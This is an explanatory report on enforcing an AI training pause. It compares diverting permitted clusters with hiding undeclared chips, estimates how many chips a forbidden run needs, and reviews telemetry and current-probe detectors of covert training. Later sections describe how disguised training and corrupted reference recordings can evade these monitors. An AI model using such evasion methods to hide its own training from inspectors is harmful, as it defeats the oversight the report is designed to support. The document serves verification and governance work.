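# Covert AI training during a pause: misusing permitted clusters compared with hiding undeclared chips

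## What a pause forbids, what it leaves running, and two ways to cheat

An AI pause is a rule, set by one government or agreed among several, that temporarily forbids training more powerful AI systems. It would probably leave part of the world's AI hardware running, because companies and ordinary users depend on existing models and scientists run simulations on the same chips. A government or company could then secretly break the pause by training on clusters that are allowed to run, or on chips that nobody reported. Inspectors have limited staff and access, and where they should look first depends on how much hardware each method requires and how well they can check each one.

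### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. The computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers call the long first stage pre-training and everything after it post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce outputs, with the parameters kept fixed.

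Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, a grader scores the attempts, and a training step then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a cluster doing reinforcement learning can spend much of its time on work that resembles serving customers. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts reinforcement learning as training, along with any other process that optimises a model's parameters.

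Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. They usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. This lets an inspector add up chips of different kinds. Scher and colleagues set one H100e at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Real workloads fall well short of the peak, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. At 50% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, less computation than developers already used for some models in 2025.

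Spreading training over many chips makes it faster, but the chips have to exchange data frequently. Usually each chip processes a slice of the examples, and after every step the chips pool their corrections so that they all start the next step with the same updated model. The largest models also exceed the memory of any one chip, so groups of chips hold pieces of the model and pass intermediate results back and forth throughout. Inference on a large model needs a group of chips too, but separate copies don't need to exchange anything, so an operator can run thousands of them in different cities. Scher and colleagues write that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much higher bandwidth between chips than inference does. Some of the proposed checks on permitted clusters rely on this difference.

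### Two designs for a pause

As of early December 2026, no such pause is in force. The nearest thing to a diplomatic opening came in September, when the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but set no limit on training. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the Trump-Xi summit ended without a binding agreement on AI. The rules an inspector would enforce therefore exist only as proposals, which differ considerably.

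Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, describes a "soft pause" in *d/acc*, in which the world would cut the computing power available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99% for a year or two at a moment of danger. He would prefer to rely on legal liability for the harm that AI does, but would want the world to be able to make this cut if he became convinced that liability was too weak. In the more advanced version, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so they would authorise either every machine or none, which makes it hard to exempt, say, an army. He describes the scheme as a temporary stopgap because he thinks that what takes a supercomputer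 today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

Because the signature is all-or-nothing, no industrial cluster fitted with the chip should be running once the signing bodies stop signing. The remaining 1 to 10% of the world's computing would consist largely of hardware outside the scheme, such as consumer machines and chips in small countries that Buterin does not want to coerce. There would be almost no permitted residual compute, meaning declared computing power that a pause allows to keep running. Chips built before the requirement would also lack the lock, so governments would need either years of lead time or another way to shut those machines down. Buterin also mentions other tools, such as registering hardware and verifying its location, and a pause built on those could let chosen clusters keep running.

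The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, is meant to last much longer, potentially for decades. It dates from November 2025 and takes the form of a treaty, with a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits fall on the size of training runs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans new training runs.
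- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP.
- From 10^22 FLOP up to those limits, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to review, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

The ban's threshold is lower than the amount of computing developers had already used to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate they use. The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were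 free to download. A treaty could not recall them, but it could stop anyone from improving them on a large scale.

The draft also allows exceptions, such as those for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and some of these could exceed the ban's limits under supervision. So a reading that proves a permitted cluster is training something would not by itself prove a violation. The inspector would still have to establish which model was being trained, under which approval, and how large the run had become.

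Registration covers hardware rather than training runs. Any set of chips above 16 H100e counts as a cluster if the chips are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together on one task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore count. A separate memory test covers sets of slower chips with a lot of memory. Governments would have 120 days to move clusters into declared facilities, where they would be monitored continuously. The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would exempt nearly all hobbyists, and under optimistic assumptions a set that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

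### How much computing stays on

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, operators of declared clusters could keep serving models that existed when the agreement took effect, such as the existing versions of ChatGPT. Factories could keep making AI chips if monitors tracked each chip from fabrication to a declared cluster, although the coalition's governing council could cap annual output. Residual compute might even grow while the agreement was in force.

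A cluster may keep running only if the coalition's technical staff can get enough assurance about what it is doing. Otherwise, its operator must power it off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off. The amount of computing left on therefore depends partly on how good the checks are. Scher and colleagues expect that current technology for monitoring chips remotely has security holes, and that verification would require either a continuous presence on site or a shutdown until better tools exist. Far less computing might therefore stay on in the first months than the draft's text permits.

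It also depends on a judgement about what inference can do. According to the draft's commentary, as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their ordinary use to speed progress towards superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. The same commentary warns that checking inference for dangerous uses is much harder than checking whether someone is building a new model, and that delay makes the problem worse. A negotiator drafting terms at the end of 2026 would have to make that judgement again, and might allow less.

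A hypothetical country with 1 million H100e shows how much the designs differ. Suppose the soft pause cuts its computing by the same percentage as everyone else's, all its remaining computing is in declared clusters (a generous assumption, given how the signature scheme works), and a forbidden run needs 10,000 H100e.

| Design | H100e still running | Share taken by a 10,000-H100e run |
|---|---|---|
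| Soft pause, 99% cut | 10,000 | 100% |
| Soft pause, 90% cut | 100,000 | 10% |
| Draft treaty, all declared use verified | up to 1,000,000 | 1% or a little more |

Under the deepest cut, a cheater would have to take over every permitted chip in the country and stop its normal work, and customers would notice before any inspector did. Under the draft treaty, the same run would take up only 1% of the national workload and go unnoticed. Whether permitted clusters are a serious danger therefore depends on which pause is meant.

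### The two routes and their borderline cases

Diversion is the use of declared, permitted chips for forbidden training. The other way to cheat is to train on undeclared chips, which nobody registered even though the agreement required it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research institute RAND, divides inspection along nearly the same line. Under its division, a verifier has to establish both that declared clusters have no large undeclared uses and that no large undeclared clusters exist. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

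An operator, the party that runs the chips, can divert them by reporting a false purpose for a piece of work or by leaving it out of the report. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems. In both cases the chips are registered and inspectors know where they are, but they lack a true account of how the chips are used. The verifier, the party that checks, has two methods against diversion. Workload classification uses physical or electronic readings to tell whether a chip is training, serving a model or doing something else. Compute accounting checks that declared work explains nearly all the computing a cluster could have done. If chips are undeclared, the verifier may not know where they are, so it starts with chip accounting, which compares the chips that factories made and sold with the chips that inspectors can locate.

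Most cases are easy to classify, but some are not. If a front company rents time on a registered cluster and trains a forbidden model there, that is diversion, even if the cluster's owner suspected nothing, because the chips were declared but used in a way the agreement does not allow. Who is to blame is a separate question. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they can reasonably be expected to spot one sooner than a foreign inspector. A provider that stayed silent would then look complicit.

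Unregistered chips inside a registered building belong to the second route, hiding undeclared chips. Inspectors already visit the site, but even a perfect account of what the declared chips are doing would not reveal the extra ones. Baker and colleagues distinguish a cluster, the equipment, from a data centre, the facility that houses it, and they list undeclared clusters in known data centres as a separate task. A chip that still works after its owner has reported it as scrapped also belongs to the second route. In principle, Scher and colleagues' proposal would address this by treating broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

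Sets of 16 H100e or fewer are harder to classify. They may lawfully stay off the register, so they do not count as undeclared chips here unless someone combines them into a larger cluster, which the draft forbids. A single small set that trained past 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement without fitting either route. That training would take two years. The delay is reassuring if the pause lasts only one or two years, but less so if the agreement is meant to last for decades, especially if algorithms continue to improve.

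Chips in a country that never joined fit neither definition, since nobody there had a duty to register them. Baker and colleagues point out that such a country could misuse its chips directly or rent them to a member. For detection, renting resembles hiding undeclared chips, because checks on members' declared clusters would not reach those machines.

A cheater could use both routes. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheater will pick whichever check is weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. They add that a violation too small to notice in declared clusters and another too small to notice among undeclared chips might together make up a large one. To allow for this, they propose a buffer, for example flagging violations on each route at half the size that the agreement as a whole treats as large.

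### Three meanings of "less hardware"

People who compare the two routes often ask which one needs less hardware. "Needs less hardware" has at least three meanings, and the answer can depend on which one is meant.

Diversion has a clear advantage in the number of new chips a cheater must obtain, which is zero because the cheater uses chips that are already installed, powered and paid for. To take the undeclared route, a cheater must buy every chip outside the tracked supply or hold it back when the register is drawn up, and either act can leave records or witnesses.

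Diversion may need more chips for the forbidden run itself than a hidden cluster would. A run of a given size takes the same number of operations wherever it happens, so the number of chips needed depends on how long the cheater can wait and what utilisation the cluster reaches. A verifier can impose an interconnect limit on permitted clusters, but not on hidden ones. The limit caps the data passing between groups of chips at a level meant to allow inference but prevent large-scale training. If it cut utilisation from 40% to 20%, the same run would need twice as many chips to finish in the same time.

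The share of the national stock matters because every measurement has an error. Baker and colleagues note that verification often relies on sampling and approximation, and may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. Suppose inspectors can account for the use of declared chips to within 2%. In the made-up country under the draft treaty, with 1 million H100e running, up to 20,000 H100e could go unexplained, so a diversion of 10,000 would be within the error. After a 90% cut, the error would be only 2,000 H100e, and the same diversion would stand out. A cut doesn't reduce the error in the search for undeclared chips, because chip accounting starts from all the chips the country ever received, whether they are switched on or not. A 2% error there is still 20,000 H100e, however deep the cut.

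## How many chips a forbidden training run needs

If inspectors cannot account for 20,000 H100e, they need to know whether that much computing power is enough for a forbidden training run. That depends on the size of the run, how long the cheater can wait and how much useful work the chips do.

### The formula

A chip's useful speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation. Multiply that by the length of the run in seconds, and the result is the number of operations one chip contributes. Dividing the whole run by that number gives the chips needed:

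chips = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 10^21 useful FLOP in 30 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs from 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 970 H100e for 30 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 16,200 H100e for 180 days, with each chip contributing about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

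The 40% is an assumption that must account for all lost time, including hardware failures and time chips spend waiting for data from one another. The formula covers only the final run. Developers usually do smaller trial runs first, and a cheater who did these on the same chips would need more time or more hardware.

### The draft treaty's own figures

Scher and colleagues calculate that one H100e would take 116.9 days to reach their limit of 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer needs approval, and that 16 would take 7.3 days. The formula gives the same answers only at 100% utilisation. One chip then performs 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second and needs about 10.1 million seconds, or 116.9 days, and 16 chips need a sixteenth of that.

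According to the notes to the draft, the figures assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this equals its full 16-bit speed, which no real cluster reaches. A cheater who trained in 16-bit at 40% utilisation would need two and a half times as long.

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10^24 FLOP, draft's assumptions | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit at 40% |
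|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.9 days |

Sets of up to 16 H100e may stay off the register. That limit does much more to prevent secret new models than secret improvements to existing ones. The first row suggests that sets this small are safe to exempt where new models are concerned, but the draft's limit for further training of an existing model is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100e would reach it in 73 days on the draft's assumptions, or in about six months at 40% utilization. At the other end of the table, a training run on 10,000 H100e could break the ban in three days. Governments would update the register only every 90 days, so inspectors could not rely on it to catch such a run.

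Number formats also complicate the count of chips. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, Vladimir Nesov puts Nvidia's newer Rubin chip at 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, whereas older chips were about twice as fast. If a register rated Rubin chips only by their 16-bit speed, 16,200 H100e of them could finish a 10^26 run in 8-bit in about 41 days at 40% utilisation, compared with 90 days for actual H100s. The draft offers a second way to rate a chip, which multiplies its speed by the number of bits in the format. Inspectors could remove the discrepancy by applying this method to the 8-bit speed.

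### Waiting longer, or using chips better

For a run of fixed size, doubling the time halves the number of chips. Doubling utilisation has the same effect.

| Time allowed for 10^26 FLOP | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 195,000 H100e | 97,400 H100e | 77,900 H100e |
| 90 days | 65,000 H100e | 32,500 H100e | 26,000 H100e |
| 180 days | 32,500 H100e | 16,200 H100e | 13,000 H100e |
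| 1 year | 16,000 H100e | 8,000 H100e | 6,400 H100e |
| 2 years | 8,000 H100e | 4,000 H100e | 3,200 H100e |

The number of chips needed depends most on how long the run lasts, which the cheater chooses. A longer run needs fewer chips, but the smaller cluster has to escape notice for longer, and a short pause might end before the run does.

Inspectors have more influence over utilisation. Limiting traffic between chips could push a diverted cluster towards the left-hand column, and a cheater who spread hidden chips over several sites might need extra hardware for similar reasons.

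### What a run of 10^26 FLOP buys in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). According to backslashN, Anthropic also said that many took considerably less, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A cluster of 16,200 H100e running for 180 days at 40% utilisation performs about 10^26 FLOP, so it could have trained most of the year's Claude models, one per run.

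Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working guess for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger future model. Completing those runs in 180 days would require about 49,000 and 244,000 H100e, respectively.

The two writers disagree about what this means for a pause. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figure is bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A proposal known as Plan A, for example, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov replies that the threat to such agreements depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP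 and the methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it with those methods would still take 10^26 FLOP. His figures are guesses, but he is right that inspectors need to know the size of the smallest dangerous model, which they can't learn from the size of a typical one.

### How better algorithms shrink the run

Better algorithms don't change how many chips a run of a given size needs. A run of 10^26 FLOP still takes 16,200 H100e for 180 days, but it produces a more capable model, and a smaller run is enough to match the model that 10^26 FLOP used to produce.

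*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews several estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given performance falls. One estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that it halved every 8.4 months in pre-training (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of about 2.7 a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which is consistent with the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume.

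*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a more recent, higher estimate. It includes a direct check for later models that match the ability of earlier ones with less computing. Across 12 models, the training computation needed fell by a factor of 5 a year. The sample is small, but the result is within the range of the older estimate.

The next table applies both rates to a run that takes 10^26 FLOP at the outset and lasts 180 days.

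| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Fivefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,200 H100e | 16,200 H100e |
| 1 | 5,400 H100e | 3,200 H100e |
| 2 | 1,800 H100e | 650 H100e |
| 3 | 600 H100e | 130 H100e |

If these rates held, a cheater could match the original model with 16 H100e, which need no registration, after just over six years at the slower rate or just over four at the faster one.

The later rows probably exaggerate the decline, because many improvements save more in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each input passes through only part of the model. It might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. So as these improvements shrink the forbidden run,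 they also save the cheater less.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the total gain from algorithmic progress over ten years could be as low as a factor of 20 for runs of about 10^16 FLOP. An earlier estimate had put the gain at a factor of 22,000. Spread evenly over the decade, these are gains of 1.35 and 2.7 times a year. The lower rate cannot simply replace the higher one, because a run of 10^16 FLOP is far too small to matter to an inspector, but no single yearly rate describes runs of every size.

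Progress also comes in jumps. In the same study, 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of computing, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, the kind behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite a much smaller estimate, a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing needed, but even that equals about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would cut the 16,200 H100e to about 2,250, possibly with little warning.

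A pause could slow this progress. The draft treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, and would limit approved runs to listed techniques. If the ban worked, the number of chips a forbidden run needs would stay close to its level on the day the pause began. Inspectors would have to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new algorithm. Each year of progress before the pause would still reduce the number of chips a cheater needs.

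### Why reinforcement learning blurs the measure

The formula assumes that a run is one kind of work with one utilisation. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, which is inference, and updating the parameters, so an inspector has to decide which operations to count. Scher and colleagues define training broadly, which suggests counting both, but their definition doesn't mention the attempts separately.

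Suppose a run uses 10^26 FLOP, three quarters of it to generate attempts. (The share is invented and would vary from run to run.) An inspector who counted only the updates would record 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the total.

The two kinds of work can also differ in utilisation. A language model writes its output one small piece at a time, and chips often spend much of that time fetching the model from memory. If the chips reached 20% utilisation while generating attempts and 40% during updates, the formula would need two terms:

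chips = (generation FLOP / 0.2 + update FLOP / 0.4) / (peak speed × seconds)

For the same 180 days, the number of chips needed rises from 16,200 to about 28,400 H100e. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a forbidden run nominally smaller while increasing the hardware it occupies.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between the size of pre-training and the ability of the finished model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins and so leaves out everything it learns afterwards. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's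 GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and the evaluation settings varied, so small differences mean little.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning, though that doesn't prove reinforcement learning caused it. Still, a cheater who already has a strong model may gain a lot from further training alone. Reaching the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on such training would take about 97 H100e running for 30 days at 40% utilisation.

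### The reference run

The following sections use the example of a 10^26 FLOP run that lasts 180 days at 40% utilisation, which needs 16,200 H100e. At mid-2025 prices of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, these chips would cost roughly $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the run would have used about 0.1% of them.

In the hypothetical country with 1 million H100e, the run would use 1.6% of the chips, which is within a 2% error in accounting for chip use. After a 90% cut in the number of chips running, it would use 16% of those still running. After a 99% cut, only 10,000 H100e would still be running, and the run would use all of them for 292 days.

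The reference run is an illustration, not the point at which training becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows where that point is, which is one reason their draft treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the reference run. A cheater could reach that limit with about 160 H100e in the same 180 days, so a check that can catch the reference run could still miss a serious breach of the treaty.

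## Telling training from permitted work by chip readings and power draw

Inspectors could read an operator's code to learn what a declared cluster is computing, but code is a trade secret, and a cheating operator could show them one program and run another. Workload classification instead uses physical signs, such as a chip's power draw and memory use, to identify the type of work. Researchers who tested it in 2026 caught ordinary training almost every time and disguised training less reliably. But most of them worked with single chips or small groups, and a false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one chip can produce more false alarms than inspectors can check when they monitor a million.

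### Why training leaves a physical trace

During inference, a chip only runs text forward through the model (the forward pass). Training adds two steps. In the backward pass, the chip works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the update step, it changes the parameters. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same text, as Rahman and Tajdari explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). An operator can use that energy more slowly but can't avoid using it.

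The threefold difference alone doesn't help an inspector much, because a power meter doesn't measure how much text a chip has processed. Training on one page uses about as much energy as reading three. Rahman and Tajdari also looked at how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of the 286 deliberately difficult examples of non-training work they tried, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

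The pattern over time is more distinctive. Each update step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly dips. Memory use also gives clues, such as how quickly it climbs and levels off when a job starts. In a large cluster, the chips also pause together to pool their corrections, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls, typically about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, sudden changes across many chips moved the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts.

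Power draw also varies during inference. A chip draws more power while it processes a prompt than while it generates the answer, because it spends much of the generation time waiting for data from memory. But customers send requests at irregular times, so these changes usually don't repeat at regular intervals.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that simpler readings would be enough against a government that wants to cheat. Training and inference often differ in utilisation, but they estimate that an operator could hide the difference at perhaps 20% higher cost. Number formats are also a poor guide, since some developers train in the 8-bit formats that people associate with inference.

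### Readings built into the chip

Nvidia chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and several other measurements. Software can collect these once a second without slowing the chip. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 had nothing to do with AI. Almost half the training runs were disguised.

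They then fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell training from everything else. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. When they left one chip model out of the fitting and tested the forest on that chip, accuracy was at least 99%.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises that beat the detector, then refitted it with examples of them until it caught every disguise it had been fitted on. Because a real cheater might use a disguise that inspectors have never seen, the researchers also fitted the detector without each of the 20 families of disguise in turn and tested it on the missing one, where it caught 92% on average. Among the 18 families designed without access to the detector's inner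 workings, the two lowest rates were 59% and 80%. For the two designed with that access, the rates were 87% and 43%.

Rahman and Tajdari treat such access as a disaster, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's detector, but under a treaty it might be normal. Rival governments would probably want to examine any detector that could be used to accuse them of cheating, and they can then design training to evade it. Negotiators should therefore plan on a detection rate as low as 43% unless the inspectorate can keep its detector secret. Even a secret detector might catch only 59% of training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

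The readings must also be genuine, but they pass through software that the operator controls. A tenant who rents the chips has less control, but the owner could alter the figures. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need hardware that prevents tampering, a digital signature on every reading, and a way to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that inspectors can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. It tests whether timing and memory measurements can still indicate how heavily the chip is being used, and concludes that they could complement other checks.

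### A probe that belongs to the inspector

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the electricity that flows into the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Of the recordings, 930 showed ordinary work and 680 showed training disguised as inference.

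Their detector sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but nearly all the useful information lay in slow changes. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the detector on four disguises, again fitting it each time without the disguise being tested. The detector caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of them and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. They then added a second test, which looks only for the brief dip in power at the update step, and the rate for the fourth disguise rose to at least 98%. The second test is promising, but they designed it after they knew where the detector was weak, and a cheater could respond with a new disguise. The second test also added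 some false alarms on recordings not used to set its threshold.

Both this disguise and the one that Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught only 43% of the time change a small part of an existing model, so they are better suited to improving a model than to building a new one. This makes the detection rates less worrying for new models, but the draft treaty also restricts further training of existing models.

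Disguising training also slows it, by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the loss. If the reference run slowed by the same amounts, it would need 22,500 to 53,000 H100e, compared with 16,200 without a disguise. So even an imperfect check increases the computing power a cheater has to divert.

### Comparing the chip with a recording of declared work

A detector fitted to examples of training may not work well on somebody else's cluster. Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on his own recordings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. One version wrongly flagged training in every sample of a model reading prompts. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

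Scher and Thiergart propose instead that inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record the chips' readings as a reference. After that, inspectors need the code again only if the readings depart from the reference. A cheater then has to make training look like one particular permitted job, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

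Kimpson tested this idea with a current probe on one H200. He recorded the chip's current while it sat idle and while a small language model processed prompts and generated answers. He fitted a detector to these recordings, which included no training. The detector classified five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive segments were suspicious.

On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training inside declared inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, though he counted 47 as caught because an alarm was already on when they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. He did not test the kind of disguise that had been hardest for the earlier detectors to catch.

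Kimpson found two ways a bad reference recording can ruin the check. One is leaving out a permitted job, which the monitor then flags as suspicious. When idle time was left out, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice this quickly and could make a new recording.

A corrupted recording is more dangerous, because the monitor can miss training without raising extra alarms on permitted work. Kimpson uses one set of recordings to fit the detector and another to set its alarm threshold. When about 5% of the threshold set was training, the monitor detected none of the hidden training run that most resembled permitted work. An honest mistake could have a similar effect. In one test, he included idle time in the threshold set but not the fitting set, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

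Inspectors therefore need to watch the chips while they make the reference, and then test the monitor with work that they know is training. Some of that training has to closely resemble the permitted work. Openly run training would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, which flagged only 0.17% of it, but not the monitor with the corrupted threshold, which still flagged nearly all of it.

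One day's recording isn't enough either. Kimpson found that comparing work with a short reference recording from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. Inspectors would have to return several times, and again whenever the operator introduced a new model.

### False alarms across a million chips

If inspectors fitted Kimpson's monitor to every chip in the hypothetical country with 1 million H100e, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 114,000 false alarms an hour. If one inspector needed five minutes to clear each alarm, 9,500 inspectors would have to be working at all times.

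The real number of false alarms could be much higher or lower, because Kimpson's chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It ran declared inference for only 0.475 hours, with no false alarms. This is enough data to show only that the false alarm rate during inference is probably below 6.3 an hour. At that upper limit, a million chips running inference would produce 6.3 million false alarms an hour.

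Inspectors could check a random sample instead. In this country, the reference run would occupy about 1.6% of the chips, so a 1% sample, or 10,000 chips, would include about 160 diverted ones. With Rahman and Tajdari's lowest detection rate, 43%, and a false-positive rate of 3%, one reading from each chip would produce about 69 true flags and 300 false ones. The chance that a flagged chip had been diverted would be less than one in five. At the 87% detection rate, there would be about 139 true flags and the same number of false ones as before.

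The total number of flags might reveal cheating even if inspectors could not tell which flags were true, but they would need to know the local false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. An honest country would produce about 300 flags and this one about 365, a difference that chance would rarely explain. But an honest country with a false-positive rate of 3.65% would also produce 365. Rahman and Tajdari give their detector's overall accuracy to within 0.84 percentage points.

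A second reading of the same chips would remove most false flags if its errors were independent of the first reading's. The table shows the effect for the full country and after a 90% cut in running chips, when the reference run would occupy about 16% of the chips still running.

| Chips running | Chips sampled | Flags required | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
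| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | One | 69 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Two | 30 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | One | 69 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Two | 30 | 1 |

The deeper cut makes inspection much easier because inspectors take a tenth as many readings, find the same number of diverted chips and have far fewer chips doing permitted work to rule out.

Reinforcement learning makes covert training harder to detect. In the earlier example, three quarters of the operations generated attempts, and the run needed about 28,400 H100e. If an operator generated attempts on some chips and updated the model on others, only about 4,000 chips would run the backward pass and the update step. A 1% sample would include about 40 of them, and the detector would flag 17 of those at the lowest detection rate. The other diverted chips would be running inference, and a detector that looks for training would correctly classify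 them as inference.

Small runs could escape sampling. If a cheater spent 180 days reaching the draft treaty's limit for new models, a 1% sample would include only one or two of the roughly 160 chips involved.

### Pooling evidence, and why misses repeat

The two-flag figures in the table are optimistic because errors tend to repeat. An unusual but legitimate program that causes one false alarm will probably cause another. Disguised training that escapes detection once will probably escape it again, on the same chip and on every other chip doing the same job. In the extreme case, a second reading flags the same chips as the first, and inspectors learn nothing from it.

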